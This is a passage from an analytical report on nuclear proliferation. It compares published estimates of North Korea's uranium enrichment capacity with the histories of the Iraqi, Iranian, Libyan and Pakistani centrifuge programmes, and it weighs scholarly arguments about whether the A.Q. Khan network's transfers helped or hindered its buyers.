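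Lewis and Lair (2025), two American specialists in satellite imagery, apply this to Kangson, a plant near Pyongyang. They assume 24 cascades of 164 centrifuges, or 3,936 in total. At 4 SWU each, these would provide 15,744 SWU a year, which Lewis and Lair convert to about 73 kg of HEU.

The number of cascades is the most reliable of these figures, because observers can count at least some of them. The output per machine is much less reliable. It comes from what the engineers told Hecker in 2010, and analysts accept it because it fits the P-2, the early import records and the outward appearance of the machines. Iran's IR-1s produced about 0.8 SWU each, much less than Iran claimed. If North Korea's centrifuges fell short of their claimed output by the same proportion, its real production would be less than half the estimates.

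The pictures still changed estimates of North Korea's HEU production considerably. VERTIC, a British non-profit that studies how to verify arms agreements, had estimated that North Korea could have made between 280 kg and 2.1 tonnes by the end of 2023. VERTIC's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* (2025) used the photographs from Kangson and Yongbyon and gave an estimate of 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes by the end of 2025. The photographs had shown that the newer halls held more machines for their size than analysts had assumed. VERTIC also noted that the cascades in the pictures looked suited to low-enriched uranium, but it did not find this reassuring, because other cascades could have been out of view.

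Independent estimates agree well for the plants that existed before 2026. The Korea Daily's *South Korea assesses North Korea's newly unveiled HEU facility* reports that South Korean intelligence put Yongbyon and Kangson together at 10,000 to 12,000 centrifuges and 200 to 240 kg of HEU a year. Lewis and Lair and VERTIC reach about the same figures. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three estimates start from similar photographs and probably from similar assumptions about the centrifuge. The two open-source estimates for the building that Kim visited in June 2026 differ by almost a factor of two.

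| | Lewis and Lair, June 2025 | VERTIC, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HEU a year from the older plants | 232 kg | About 215 kg |
| Cascades in the new plant | 24, 28 or 32 | 28 |
| Centrifuges in the new plant | 4,592 (with 28 cascades) | 9,184 |
| HEU a year from the new plant | 85 kg (with 28 cascades) | About 160 kg |
| Total HEU a year | 317 kg | About 375 kg |

The VERTIC figures for the new plant come from a summary in Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) gives VERTIC's total for all plants as 90,900 SWU a year. VERTIC assumes nearly the same output per machine as Lewis and Lair, but exactly twice as many machines in each cascade of the new plant (328).

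Lewis and Lair based their estimate on the width of a single hall, a year before the photographs showed cascades on two floors. Twenty-eight cascades spread over two floors would each have far more room, so VERTIC's larger cascades would fit. That does not prove that North Korea built the larger cascades, and Lewis and Lair were still using the smaller number in November 2026. According to Financial News (2026), the IAEA said it could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade contained, how well they performed or how much of the time they ran.

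By the IAEA's rule of thumb of 25 kg of HEU per weapon, the new plant could supply about three weapons a year on the lower figure and six on the higher one. Both figures are for a plant that runs at full capacity and makes only HEU, but Yongbyon's light-water reactor, which has been operating since April 2026, needs low-enriched fuel.

### When Kangson started

Analysts disagreed for years about whether Kangson was an enrichment plant. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California were the first to publicly identify it as a secret one. Its main hall is almost the same length as the first halls at Yongbyon and at Kahuta in Pakistan. In December 2020 Heinonen published an article arguing that Kangson was not an enrichment plant. Lewis and Lair later matched the photographs of September 2024 to Kangson, which was evidence against his view, and the IAEA now refers to the site as an enrichment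 facility.

It is still uncertain when Kangson began operating. Lewis and Lair list it as complete in 2003, but that is when the building was finished, and satellite images cannot show when the centrifuges inside began to run. The starting date affects estimates of North Korea's whole stockpile. At 73 kg a year, a plant that ran at full capacity from 2003 would have made about half a tonne of HEU by 2010, when Hecker saw what he took to be the first large North Korean plant to become public.

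A start in 2003 is unlikely. North Korea would have had to fill the hall with nearly 4,000 working machines about three years after its samples arrived, while it was still buying the materials to make them. Under Heinonen's schedule, it could have had only 1,000 to 2,000 machines by 2005, even if all went well. Engineers probably installed Kangson's cascades gradually over the following years. Hecker reasoned that the Yongbyon centrifuges first ran at a hidden site, which may have been Kangson, although Heinonen believed there was also a separate research site.

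### New plants in 2026

The building that Kim visited in June 2026 went up quickly. In *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026), Beyond Parallel, a project of the Washington think tank CSIS, uses satellite images to trace its construction from the first excavations in December 2024 to a nearly finished exterior in June 2025. The IAEA reported that month that the building resembled the Kangson facility. According to Davenport's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (2026), state media showed Kim inside on 3 June 2026 without saying where he was. Five days later, the IAEA said that the interior matched the building at Yongbyon.

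Kim said on the visit that capacity to make weapons-grade material had "more than doubled" in the five years to 2025. Lewis and Lair's figures support this only if the new plant is included. They count 52 cascades before 2021, 76 by the end of 2024 and 104 with the new plant, exactly double the first figure. VERTIC's estimate of larger cascades would make the increase greater. 38 North's *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) also supports the claim only with the new plant included. Kim was therefore apparently counting the plant, although North Korea did not inaugurate it until after the five years had ended.

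In its annual report dated 28 August 2026, the IAEA called the building Yongbyon's second enrichment facility and said it could hold up to 28 cascades, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*. The agency also saw signs that an annex at Kangson, built in 2024, had been operating since January. On 18 November, Grossi told the IAEA's board that North Korea had started extending the original Yongbyon plant in mid-September and had finished the outside by late October, as Arab News reported in *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026).

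Lair, Ford and Lewis (2026) think in *Keeping up with the Kangs* that the extension will probably hold centrifuges. Images taken before the roof was complete show no interior walls, which offices would need, and North Korea fitted 12 cascades into a similarly narrow space at Kangson. But the extension sits awkwardly across the old main entrance and could have another purpose. If it holds 12 cascades, it would add about 37 kg of HEU a year.

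North Korea may have more plants. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that four were running every day, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). Beyond Parallel urges caution about naming sites that no inspector has seen, citing Kumchang-ni, a suspected underground nuclear site where American inspectors found nothing nuclear in the late 1990s.

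### Why North Korea succeeded

North Korea received both of the network's centrifuge models and mass-produced the better one, the P-2, as Pakistan had decided to do in the 1980s. If North Korea's machines each achieve 4 SWU a year, Iran would have needed more than 60,000 IR-1s to match the 12,464 centrifuges that Lewis and Lair counted in the older plants. The choice of design explains the plants' productivity, but it doesn't explain why North Korea was able to build them, since Libya and Iran also had the P-2 drawings.

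The North Koreans also spent time with people who already made and ran the machines, which Libya's technicians apparently never did. At Kahuta, they could see what a good part looked like and ask why an assembly had failed. Nobody has published what they learned, so the value of the visits is an inference, but it fits the timing. North Korea had weak results for a decade or so before it cooperated with Khan's laboratory, and it had a plant of 2,000 machines about ten years after that cooperation.

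They returned to an industry that could use what they had learned. North Korea had already taken apart a Soviet missile, learned to make copies and sold them abroad, and it had built its plutonium reactors from published literature. Both tasks required precise manufacturing, patient testing and managers who could run a large project, all of which Libya lacked. The missiles also gave North Korea something to offer Pakistan.

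North Korea pursued enrichment more steadily than Iran or Libya. It kept its programme going through the Agreed Framework, years of talks at which it denied having one, and UN sanctions from 2006. Hecker thinks it had done little with enrichment until the late 1990s, which would date its commitment from then.

Inspectors might have slowed the programme or exposed it earlier, as they did in Iran. The IAEA monitored only the plutonium facilities at Yongbyon between 2007 and 2009, and nothing there after April 2009. The lack of inspections also makes comparisons with Iran and Libya misleading, because inspectors learned of the centrifuge breakdowns in those countries. North Korea's engineers may have failed just as often before 2010, but the country has shown outsiders only clean halls with every centrifuge in place.

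### The first bomb used plutonium

North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, used plutonium, so the centrifuges did not supply its material. The country had been extracting plutonium since 1989, and by the CIA's estimate it had enough for at least two weapons before the 1994 freeze. No public evidence suggests that the centrifuges helped to build the first bomb in any other way.

Khan's centrifuge designs may have hastened North Korea's plutonium bomb through their political effects. In October 2002 the United States confronted North Korea over uranium enrichment, and the Agreed Framework collapsed. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and extracted plutonium from 8,000 fuel rods that the agreement had kept in storage. Hecker blames the Bush administration for ending the agreement without preparing for the consequences, but he considers the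 intelligence largely right.

Enrichment has since made a much larger arsenal possible. South Korea's unification minister estimated in March 2026 that North Korea had extracted about 100 kg of plutonium in 30 years, enough for some 20 weapons. The 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes of HEU estimated by VERTIC would be enough for another 72 to 104 weapons at 25 kg each. The Federation of American Scientists put the number of warheads at about 60 that month, so either North Korea has not turned all of its HEU into weapons or the estimates of its output are too high.

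## Programmes that did not buy from Khan

Iran needed 19 years to run its first full cascade, and Libya never completed one. Nobody knows how long either country would have taken without Khan's help, so it is impossible to tell from their records how much that help mattered. The best available evidence comes from states that developed centrifuges by other means. Khan offered to help Iraq, but it relied on German engineers, and more than a dozen other countries worked largely from their own research.

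### Iraq and its German engineers

After Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build a nuclear weapon. Iraq's centrifuge project began in the summer of 1987, a few months after Iran made its first purchase from the Khan network. Wood and colleagues write that the project floundered until several disaffected German engineers came to help. Iraq then built a modified version of an old Urenco design and tested it days before the US-led coalition attacked in January 1991.

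Iraq had a centrifuge to test after about three and a half years. At the same point in its own programme, Iran, by its own account, had no expert advice and was still trying to understand its two dismantled centrifuges, while Iraq could consult engineers who had worked on such machines. But Iraq also spent much more, about a billion dollars on its whole weapons project in under a decade according to Hymans's *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, so the engineers' help may not fully explain its faster progress.

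Kemp writes in a chapter for *Moving Beyond Pretense*, a 2014 volume edited by Sokolski, that only Iraq and South Africa received foreign help that was both sound and early enough to speed up their centrifuge programmes. The help came from experienced German engineers in both cases. Kemp's claim about South Africa is hard to check, because the country made its bomb material by a different process and has published nothing about its early centrifuge work.

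Kemp attributes the effect of consultants like those in Iraq to hands-on guidance combined with well-annotated design documents, so the Iraqi case cannot show how much each contributed. It does suggest that documents are more useful when they explain the designers' choices and someone is there to answer questions. Pakistan's stolen plans lacked both advantages. Experienced people were not enough by themselves, though, since Libya had worked with a European expert for a decade without success.

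Iraq also achieved little. By 1991 its weapons project had produced tiny amounts of enriched uranium and no HEU, and Hymans quotes the former inspector Robert Kelley calling it "a spectacular failure". Hymans blames the leadership, which distrusted its scientists, set them against one another and let the project become dependent on exploitative foreign suppliers. He is judging the whole weapons effort, and the centrifuge work was still at an early stage when the war stopped it. A single successful test does not show how long Iraq would have needed to build a cascade.

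### Khan's offer of 1990

In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a man who said he represented Khan approached Iraq's intelligence service, the Mukhabarat. UN inspectors learned of this only after Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected in 1995 and they found the papers at his farm. In a one-page memo dated 6 October, described by Albright and Hinderstein, the Mukhabarat reported that Khan was willing to provide a weapon design, help with enrichment and buy whatever Iraq needed in Western Europe through his company in Dubai. The intermediary wanted a technical meeting first, but Khan could not attend because of the crisis over Kuwait, so the memo mentioned Greece as a place to meet a go-between. The intelligence officers thought the motive was money.

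The managers of the weapons programme suspected a sting operation but advised the Mukhabarat to ask for a sample. They later told inspectors that none came. Wood and colleagues write that Iraq declined the offer. Albright and Hinderstein think the two sides may instead have run out of time, since the war began three months later. Khan and the Pakistani government denied that there had been any offer, and the IAEA had not settled the question when its inspectors left Iraq in December 1998.

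Iraq's managers doubted the seller and never saw Khan's documents, so their caution is weak evidence about the documents' value. The episode does show that someone buying secret information from a stranger has trouble checking both the information and the seller. Libya could not easily judge the drawings it bought a few months later, and Iraq also had to wonder whether the dealer was an intelligence agent. The Iraqis could check the German engineers' advice more easily, by trying it on a machine in their own workshop. By October 1990 that machine was nearly ready for its test, so Iraq needed Khan's centrifuge drawings less than Iran had in 1987.

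### Kemp's comparison of twenty countries

The broadest study of progress without foreign help is Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). It draws on his interviews with programme directors and on previously secret American and British government studies. His chapter in Sokolski's volume lists the twenty countries and gives some of the timings. Kemp counts fourteen that succeeded without foreign assistance. Peter Jenkins counts thirteen in his review of the study for the website LobeLog, so either one case is borderline or one of the counts is wrong.

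Kemp measures the time from when a country begins to develop a centrifuge to when the machine is ready for mass production. The average is 25 months, give or take 11, for the programmes whose dates he knows. The American and British teams of the early 1960s took about 15 months. Australia's independent programme, the slowest on record, took almost six years to get a cascade working, but it never had more than six people.

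Kemp compares this average with Pakistan's six years. In his view, an inability to run a research programme can still stop a state from building a basic centrifuge, but the technology no longer can. Libya is his clearest example and Iraq a possible one. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he still sees some use in export controls because they slow the spread of better centrifuges and can make things harder for badly organised states.

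In 2017 Kemp published histories of nine countries that became able to make nuclear weapons but are not known to have immediately tried to build them. He again found that public information and basic technology had been enough. These countries, such as Australia, Brazil and Japan, were mostly in the 2014 comparison already, so the second study mainly adds detail rather than new cases.

Japan had money and excellent industry, yet its centrifuge work went slowly. Kemp partly blames a research culture in which junior engineers could not easily contradict their seniors. Brazil, which is more comparable to Pakistan or Iran than Britain is, started its programme in 1979. Its president announced in 1987 that it had enriched uranium, although the first success may have come earlier. The eight years to that announcement are well above the average, but the average is measured to an earlier milestone.

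### Whether the comparison is fair

Most of the countries in Kemp's study began with a small, simple centrifuge, while Khan's customers began with a more difficult one. This difference would matter a great deal in a study of how quickly engineers learn from documents. But Kemp asks whether the stolen designs got Pakistan to a working centrifuge sooner, and the difficulty of the machine is part of the answer, since Pakistan chose it because it had the designs. The difference therefore does not undermine his argument that the designs slowed Pakistan down.

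A more serious problem is that Kemp stops counting before a country has the plant that a weapons programme needs. He calls production a larger task than development but a technically easier one. Iran's record gives reason to doubt that it is easier, since Iran took about seven years to get from its first uranium test to a full cascade, and the suspension explains only about two of them. Iran was working with the harder machine, so its experience may exaggerate the difficulty for others. But several countries in the comparison wanted only reactor fuel or the ability to make weapons, so their records cannot show how quickly they would have built a weapons plant in a hurry.

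Some programmes described as working "without foreign assistance" also had considerable contact with experienced people. The Soviet Union developed the basic modern centrifuge with captured German and Austrian scientists, whom it released in the mid-1950s. West Germany hired two of them, and Dutch designers learned the main ideas from one at a conference. The United States brought the Austrian Gernot Zippe to the University of Virginia in 1958 to reproduce his Soviet work, then passed the technology to Britain in 1960. The two fast programmes that Kemp describes, the American and the British, therefore both benefited from a man who had already built the machine. They show what a small team can do with access to an expert better than they show what a country can do alone. Later programmes, such as those of Sweden and Italy, give Kemp's case stronger support because they began in the 1970s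 and, he writes, worked mainly from published material.

The unaided group was also richer, and included the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan, which had advanced industries and many trained engineers. Kemp explained in 2017 that a proper test would relate each country's speed to its industrial level and the priority it gave the project, but that he lacked budget and staffing figures for most programmes. There were too few cases to run this test with substitutes for those figures. He warned against treating his estimate of development time as a prediction. He also checked whether earlier experience with an older type of centrifuge had shortened development, and found a saving of 0.3 months with an uncertainty of almost a year either way, so experience may have helped a lot or not at all.

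China and India are better matches for Khan's customers, as both were poor when they started. China began in 1961 and, according to Chinese histories, was working on second-generation machines by its first nuclear test in 1964. By then it had a nuclear establishment far larger than Libya or Iran ever had.

Australia and Iran both had tiny centrifuge teams. Australia's three to six researchers had a working cascade in almost six years. After about the same time, Iran's three researchers did not have a single reliable machine, despite having drawings and parts from the network. Staff numbers alone therefore do not explain Iran's slow start. Australia had a stronger scientific base and a simpler machine, and Iran may have understated its early staffing, but it is hard to find any sign in this comparison that the purchased documents saved time.

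### Who asks for help

States may buy centrifuge technology because they cannot develop it themselves, and the same weakness may explain their slow progress. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, the summary of a presentation, says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea looked for suppliers abroad because they could not make centrifuges themselves. If that is right, Kemp's average for unaided countries does not show how the buyers would have done on their own.

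Kemp answers that most of the buyers had projects of their own before any help arrived. He thinks Pakistan's and Iran's would almost certainly have succeeded on their own. The evidence for this is stronger in Pakistan's case, since it had plans for a simpler centrifuge, while Iran had apparently done little more than search the technical literature. Libya's own project had produced nothing. A country can have a project without being able to finish it, so selection probably explains some of the gap between the two groups, and more of it for Libya than for Pakistan.

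Kemp rightly objects to analysts who study only recent cases and treat the black market as the usual route, but his own list of twenty also has a selection problem. It includes only countries known to have had centrifuge programmes, and a government that quietly gave up after two years would probably leave no trace. If there were many such failures, the true rate of success without help is lower than fourteen in twenty.

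Hymans is more pessimistic about the abilities of states. He counts seventeen weapons projects, measuring each from the decision to build a bomb to the first test or usable weapon. The first seven all succeeded, in about seven years on average, but only three of the later ten have, and those took about seventeen years. Technology became easier to obtain over this period, so he attributes the worse results to management. Most of the early projects were in states whose institutions left scientists free to make technical decisions, while most of the later ones were in developing countries where a dominant leader could interfere at will. He argues that China succeeded in nine years because General Nie Rongzhen protected his experts from politics.

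Hymans largely rejects the idea that inspections and export bans caused the slowdown, because these were weak until the early 1990s, and the later projects were already struggling by then. He and Kemp agree that organisation matters, but Kemp expects poor organisation to hold back only a small subset of states, while Hymans expects it to hold back most developing countries that try. Both could be partly right because they measure different things. A dozen good engineers can develop a centrifuge even in a badly run country if the leadership leaves them alone, but a complete weapons project needs thousands of people and many years of steady management, so a bad government has far more opportunities to do damage.

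### What American analysts expected in the 1960s

Decades before Kemp, Union Carbide estimated in a 1960 study for the US Atomic Energy Commission how many years different kinds of country would take to enrich uranium for weapons with centrifuges. It revised its estimates in 1964. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) includes both sets.

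| Type of country, with the examples given in 1960 | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of US work | 1964, with knowledge of US work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (West Germany, Sweden) | About 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate (Israel, Brazil) | About 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Non-industrial (Cuba, Egypt) | About 8 years, with help from an industrial country | Could not do it | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

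In an early attempt to measure the value of technical information, Union Carbide's analysts estimated in 1964 that knowing about American developments would cut the time an industrial country needed from eight years to five, and an intermediate country's from nine to seven. They thought information would help a non-industrial country only if it came with advisers and equipment, and that even with all three, it would need longer than an industrial country working alone.

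These forecasts were based on limited evidence. The 1960 study reported no indication that anyone had run even two connected centrifuges, although the Soviet Union had opened a centrifuge plant in 1957. The United States did not learn of the Soviet plants until after the Soviet Union collapsed. By 1964 the analysts had better evidence, because a Union Carbide team had since built and run a small cascade in about 15 months. Yet the company lengthened its estimates for countries without American knowledge. It still expected an industrial country to need eight years to build a plant, which is a further reason not to read Kemp's 25 months as the time to a bomb.

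Pakistan offers a rough check on the forecasts. Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's volume dates Pakistan's capacity to make enough HEU for about one bomb every two years to around 1983, eight years after the project began. Union Carbide's 1960 estimate, made before Khan took the centrifuge designs, was also eight years for a non-industrial country with help. One match proves little, particularly as Pakistan had Khan himself as well as the designs.

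## How much did the transfers help?

The histories of five countries allow a rough test of Union Carbide's view that information must come with advisers and equipment. Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea worked from the designs that Khan copied and later sold, while Iraq relied on German engineers. The table's dates for Iran and Libya come from the IAEA, those for Pakistan from the Carnegie Endowment and Kemp, those for North Korea from Heinonen and Hecker, and those for Iraq from Wood and colleagues.

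| Country | Help received | First transfer | First working machine | First working cascade | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Copied designs, a list of suppliers, Khan himself, foreign parts | 1975 | 1978 | Date unknown; in place by about 1983 | Nuclear weapons, tested in 1998 |
| Iran | Drawings and a few parts; later many parts, fuller drawings and technical meetings | 1987 | 1999 (with uranium) | 2003 (10 machines); 2006 (164 machines) | Thousands of centrifuges, no known weapon |
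| Libya | Some drawings; later 20 assembled machines and many parts | 1991 | 2000 (without uranium) | None | Gave up in 2003 |
| North Korea | About two dozen machines; reported time in Khan's laboratory | Late 1990s or about 2000 | Unknown | Unknown; 2,000 machines by 2010 | At least 17,000 centrifuges, probably many HEU weapons |
| Iraq | German engineers and annotated design documents | After mid-1987 | January 1991 | None | War stopped the project in 1991 |

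Pakistan had a working machine about three years after it got the designs, and Iraq had one about three and a half years after it started its project. Libya took nine years from its first drawings, and Iran took twelve. Both periods include years of little engineering work. Libya's would be longer if counted from when it hired a European expert in the early 1980s.

### The view that the help was decisive

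Albright and Hinderstein wrote in 2005 that Iran would probably not have been able to enrich uranium with centrifuges at all without the network. A year later they added that even a few components and drawings had let Iran "skip many difficult research steps". They thought the knowledge helped Iran more than the goods did. They estimated that the 500 old machines Iran bought in the mid-1990s could have made only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium a year. If so, Iran gained mainly a model to copy and parts to learn from.

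It is hard to see in Iran's timeline that the transfers let it skip steps. Pakistan did the missing research itself and still enriched uranium within about three years, while Iran took twelve years with the improved drawings. Skipping research saves time only if a team has enough people for the remaining work, and Iran's three researchers still had to learn how to assemble the machine, keep it running and make its parts. The transfers may have spared Iran years of work, even though its progress was slow.

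Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) tested statistically whether outside help makes countries more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He gave several reasons to expect that it does. Suppliers can provide working designs, and their technicians can build and even run a plant, which spares the recipient much trial and error. Importing can be cheaper than developing everything at home. A quick transfer can also give a country the ability to make a bomb before other governments have time to object.

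Kroenig recorded, for every country and year from 1945 to 2000, whether the country had yet received what he called sensitive nuclear assistance. This meant help with designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with building a plant that could produce such material. He left out missiles, research reactors, power reactors and scientific exchanges. Twelve countries qualified as recipients. He then used a hazard model, which estimates a country's risk of acquiring its first weapon in a given year if it does not already have one:

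risk in a given year = baseline risk × exp(b₁ × assistance + b₂ × industry + other factors)

Assistance is 1 for a country that has received help and 0 otherwise. Kroenig estimated b₁ at 2.09, which means that help multiplied the yearly risk by exp(2.09), or about eight. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the multiple was a little over four. When he compared recipients with the most similar non-recipients, it was more than thirteen. Industry made an even larger difference. Countries that produced steel and could generate a substantial amount of electricity had about 31 times the risk of countries below that threshold.

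These multiples are very uncertain, because only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received help. The 95% confidence interval calculated from Kroenig's standard errors runs from about 2 to 28 for all countries, and from just over 1 to about 17 for those with weapons programmes. The result held when Kroenig removed each of the three successes in turn, but each test then relied on only two. A reviewer of his book on the subject in Pacific Affairs similarly objected that there are very few cases of proliferation and that his definitions reduce them further.

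Kroenig also presents Egypt as a country that failed because nobody would help it, although his own list records French help with plutonium technology from 1980. The political scientist Sagan criticises statistical studies that judge nuclear ability by general industrial strength instead of by the plants needed to make bomb material. Kroenig's measure of assistance largely avoids this problem because it counts help with those plants, but his measure of industry does not. Suppliers chose whom to help, and matching countries by income, rivalries and alliances cannot correct for what suppliers privately knew about the skill of a recipient's scientists.

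For Khan's customers, the kind of help matters more than the exact multiple. The Soviet Union trained Chinese technicians and sent parts for enrichment and plutonium plants. France built Israel a reactor and a plutonium plant and trained its scientists. Kroenig also reports that China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, and that Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. If so, China deserves some of the credit for Pakistan's plant. He lists only France and China as Pakistan's suppliers, so his result does not depend on the designs that Khan copied.

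Kroenig's data include Iran, Libya and North Korea as recipients that had not acquired a bomb by 2000. This is weak evidence against the value of Khan's help, because the data cover only three years after the first recorded transfers to Libya and North Korea. The study supports the idea that a government can greatly help another by sending it engineers and working plants, but it provides almost no evidence about the value of drawings and second-hand machines bought from a dealer.

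### The view that the help held buyers back

Montgomery argues that help of this kind can slow a programme down. A buyer gets devices and documents but not the skill to use them, and the design requires workshops and materials that the buyer may not have. If the buyer drops a simpler project of its own to use the imported design, as Pakistan did, it loses that work as well. It then depends on foreign suppliers for whatever it cannot make. The states that ask for help are often the least able to use it. Khan eventually made a similar complaint, saying that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how".

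Montgomery first tested this argument statistically in "Stop Helping Me", a chapter in a 2013 book. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Nuclear Renaissance and International Security*, a review of the book, he found that states that succeeded without assistance took less time than those that received it. He suggested that assistance may keep a country from developing the tacit knowledge it needs. The reviewer objected that Montgomery's unassisted group included Russia, Britain and France, which had all gained knowledge from the wartime bomb project by spying or taking part. Counting these three as assisted would make the comparison much more favorable to assistance.

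Kroenig's and Montgomery's findings do not directly contradict each other, because Kroenig estimated how likely a country was to get a bomb, while Montgomery compared how long the successful countries took. Help could raise the chance of success for weak countries that would otherwise have failed, and including them would lower the assisted group's average speed. The same figures could also result if help did harm. The averages cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the same selection problem affects Kemp's comparison of aided and unaided countries.

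Montgomery's argument depends on how much of the necessary skill documents leave out. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) examined this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, using the history of nuclear weapons and designers' recollections. They concluded that tacit knowledge was crucial to designing the weapons. If all the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important, though qualified, sense become "uninvented", and anyone who returned to the work later would partly have to reinvent them, even with the old papers.

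In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted how the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller in the 1940s not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the atomic bomb would be too easy. The physicists expected producing the material to be the hard part. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

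This evidence concerns weapon design and applies to centrifuges only by analogy, but the network's own experience is consistent with it. Albright and Hinderstein report that a South African company working for the network tried to make the rotors for Libya's order and failed. The company was an established engineering firm, and the network had detailed manufacturing information for many of the parts and could at least try to get advice from people who had made them. If this company could not make the rotors, Libya would have struggled to do so with the same information. This one failure does not show how much time good documents save, though, because even partial reinvention is easier with drawings.

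Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, blames managers more than missing skills. In his account, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel asked the head of Iraq's centrifuge team, Mahdi Obeidi, in 1987 how long a first working machine would take. Obeidi thought two years but was afraid to say so and promised one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and in the rush the rotor cracked on its first test run. Even with German help, Iraq had a machine to test only in January 1991, well after the two years Obeidi had privately estimated.

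In his 2013 essay, Hymans argues that foreign help can greatly speed up well-run projects, but that badly run ones can use little of it and may even lose ground by trying. He gives the example of Argentina's president Juan Perón, who let the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter build a secret laboratory in the late 1940s. In 1951 Perón wrongly announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion. Perón could not tell a fraud from an expert, and by backing Richter he lost the support of Argentina's own physicists. Similarly, Iraq's officials could not tell in 1990 whether Khan's offer was genuine.

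Iraq and Libya managed their projects badly in opposite ways. Kamel interfered constantly in Iraq's, whereas Braut-Hegghammer found that Gaddafi had nobody who could check his scientists' work.

North Korea is the hardest case for all of these arguments. Hymans cited its poor nuclear tests of 2006 and 2009 as evidence that badly managed states bungle even the supposedly easy steps. But North Korea had already shown Hecker 2,000 centrifuges when Hymans wrote, and it now has at least 17,000. His theory might explain this success, since he allows that Soviet-style bureaucracies could be good at large scientific projects, and North Korea's government had Soviet origins. However, he admits that the quality of state institutions is difficult to measure precisely, and if analysts call a project well managed because it succeeded, no case could disprove the theory.

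Montgomery treats North Korea as a partial exception. He credits the country with choosing the better P-2 centrifuge and moving quickly to make its parts at home, but notes that its first bomb used plutonium, so Khan did not hasten that bomb. This is correct, but judging Khan's help by the first bomb alone leaves out the centrifuges' later production of most of the country's estimated bomb material. Montgomery concludes that the spread of Khan's centrifuges was a net success for nonproliferation, which is reasonable for Libya, debatable for Iran and wrong for North Korea.

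### A trail for intelligence services

Montgomery's second argument is that the transfers made the programmes easier to detect and disrupt, whether or not the help worked. Khan's customers bought similar machines from overlapping suppliers, so an investigator who understood one programme knew what to look for in the others. Montgomery writes that American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, and had infiltrated the network so thoroughly that they could follow the parts on the *BBC China* from the factory where they were made. The network's collapse exposed the buyers' plans as well as Pakistan's. Knowledge of the machines also helped with sabotage, including the Stuxnet worm. The early warnings gave diplomats a chance to negotiate while the programmes in Iran and Libya were still small or unfinished.

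The discoveries also led governments to tighten their controls, which affected later buyers. In April 2004, according to Albright and Hinderstein, the UN Security Council required every state to outlaw the supply of nuclear weapons to non-state groups and to adopt export controls. The next month the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, agreed that its members should be able to block suspicious exports even of goods not on its control lists. Both measures depended on enforcement by each government. South Africa and Turkey, where workshops had made equipment for Libya, were already members of the group.

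The trail was much less useful before 2003 than Montgomery's account suggests. Albright and Hinderstein write that Western agencies first suspected Pakistani help to Iran by the early 1990s but did little about it. By the late 1990s they had signs of help to North Korea too. When American officials raised the matter, Pakistan usually denied it, and the United States would not or could not provide enough evidence to change Pakistan's position. Washington also often had other priorities there. The seizure of the *BBC China* came sixteen years after Khan's first major sale, and the searchers missed parts made in Turkey. News of the seizure may also have come out too early, because some members of the network apparently used the warning to destroy evidence.

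Clues of this kind can also mislead. An Iraqi order for tubes looked like a centrifuge purchase, but Montgomery notes that the tubes were for rockets. North Korea's orders for tubes suited to the P-2 were a good indicator, and samples it later gave the United States had traces of HEU on them. Even correct intelligence can have bad results, as the collapse of the Agreed Framework with North Korea showed.

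Kroenig expects outside help to make a nuclear programme easier to hide, because it shortens the time in which others could discover and stop it. He gives the example of Israel, where American agencies had few options left by the time they understood how far the project had come. His view and Montgomery's may differ mainly because help worked faster in some cases than in others. France gave Israel a reactor, a plutonium plant and training within a few years, while Iran had Khan's designs for 15 years before outsiders revealed its plants in 2002. A slow buyer keeps ordering parts, which gives investigators more chances to notice.

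*Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* presents a formal model in which a government's technical aid speeds up the recipient's programme but also gives the donor a signal of how capable the recipient's scientists are. The donor can use that signal in negotiations, though it may mistake a capable country for an incompetent one. Governments had no such information about Khan's customers until they penetrated the network.

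*Ringing In Proliferation* argues that governments should concentrate on the central supplier, in this case Pakistan, because buyers who lack tacit knowledge cannot easily help one another. Libya's experience supports this, since it could not make the missing parts itself once the network ended. The network ended too late to have the same effect on Iran, which could make every P-1 part by about 2002, or on North Korea, which was still buying large quantities of materials elsewhere up to 2008.

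### Which causes go with success

Five causes might explain why some of these countries built working plants and others did not.

| Possible cause | Pakistan | North Korea | Iran | Libya | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | P-1, then P-2 | P-2 type | P-1, then its own models | P-1; P-2 on order | Old Urenco design, modified |
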